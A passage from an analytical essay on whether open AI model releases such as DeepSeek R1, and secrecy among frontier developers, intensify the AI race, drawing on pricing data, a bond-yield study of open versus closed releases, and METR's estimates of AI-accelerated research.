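According to Epoch AI, R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, but closed developers didn't have to match that. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites two studies in which open models cost 70% to 90% less than closed models of similar ability. A long security test by AISI cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and the same with its successor three months later, but $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Customers got a better Claude model for the same money, but open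 competitors had not forced the price down. That fits the pricing model described earlier, in which an open model that trails several closed ones doesn't affect the leader's price.

OpenAI released o3-mini eleven days after R1, xAI's Grok 3 followed on 17 February, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came a week after that. If a training run takes about three months, these companies can't have built the models from R1's recipe. OpenAI had announced the larger o3 model in December, a month before R1, and released it in April. R1 may have hurried the launches, but it's not possible to tell from the dates.

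On 27 January, Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost a record $589 billion in market value as investors worried that developers who could train good models so cheaply might buy fewer chips. Developers did not cut back in any lasting way. By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, American technology companies were building data centres on a larger scale than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. This counts against the idea that a free model near the frontier discourages leaders from investing. But it isn't evidence that DeepSeek made anyone race harder, because much of the spending would probably have happened without R1.

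Progress at the frontier had sped up before R1 came out. The acceleration on Epoch AI's index came in April 2024, and Epoch AI notes a 40% acceleration that October in METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. Both roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leader jumps ahead, others work out how it did so, and the gap closes again. R1 fits this pattern, since it followed a leap by OpenAI. Its recipe brought more followers close to the leaders, who had less to learn from it because they already had reasoning models.

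### What bond markets did

Bond markets may also reflect what investors expect from open and closed AI. Björkegren examined how US government bond yields moved around 47 model releases, 23 open and 24 closed, between late 2022 and 2025. A bond's yield is the annual return from buying it at its current price. The study followed yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, and used a regression to separate releases whose periods overlapped.

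| Type of release | Change in 30-year yield | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Down 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points | 0.01 or below |
| Open | Up 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| Difference | 0.27 to 0.30 percentage points | Below 0.01 |

Corporate bonds moved in much the same way. For inflation-protected bonds, the difference was only 0.15 to 0.18 points, so changes in expected inflation could account for roughly 40% of the main result. The pattern didn't depend on any single release, and it remained when Björkegren compared the real dates with random ones, although the rise after open releases was then harder to distinguish from chance in some versions. Neither a model's score nor its distance from the frontier explained the difference, and among open models, neither did whether a Chinese company had made it.

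Björkegren suggests several explanations for higher yields. Open models let many more companies build their own AI systems, and if those companies borrow to do so, interest rates rise. Investors may also expect open AI to bring faster growth or a greater risk of catastrophe. Either expectation would give people less reason to save for the distant future, which would raise yields.

None of this measures how hard AI developers race. If a bank borrows to install an open model, yields may rise even if no developer has increased its research. Developers could also double their research budgets with little effect on 30-year yields, which depend on borrowing and saving across the whole economy. Developers also choose their release dates, and those of open and closed models may tend to choose different times. With 47 releases in under three years, other economic news could have coincided with one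 type more than the other. AI companies' share prices would be a more direct measure, but Björkegren found those results too noisy to support a conclusion.

### Less publication, faster progress

In 2022, Rethink Priorities was 70% confident that the three leading developers of language models would publish less. They have since done so, as Google DeepMind's embargo on papers shows. If secrecy alone made a race less intense, there should be some sign of it by now.

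METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic said a few days later that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

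In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread, nostalgebraist (2024) disputed METR's explanation, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up only once. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. On this account, Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale training on reasoning, but later.

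If that is right, OpenAI's secrecy may not fully explain the delay of a year or so. DeepSeek published R1's recipe in January 2025, and Anthropic released a model that could reason at length the following month, so Anthropic had the basic method long before its progress sped up. It may have needed more computing power, better training problems or details that neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek had published.

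The race continued while leaders published less, but that doesn't show what would have happened if they had published more. Full publication might have tripled progress because developers stopped repeating each other's experiments, or raised it by only half because they expected to earn less from each discovery and cut their research. The doubling that METR found is compatible with both. No group of frontier developers has tried the complete openness of Gan's model, so there is no open group to compare with the secretive ones.

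Computing power, investment and AI's own contribution to research all grew in the same years as secrecy, and any of them could have sped up progress enough to hide a calming effect of secrecy on the race. Faster progress also doesn't prove greater effort, since a company whose AI does more of the work can improve its models faster with the same budget. METR measured the pace, but outsiders still don't know how much more Anthropic spent to achieve it.

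Anthropic also withholds its own methods but can read everything that DeepSeek, Moonshot and university researchers publish. Some of its acceleration may therefore have come from research that others published, and if so, it would have progressed more slowly if everyone had been as secretive as the leaders.
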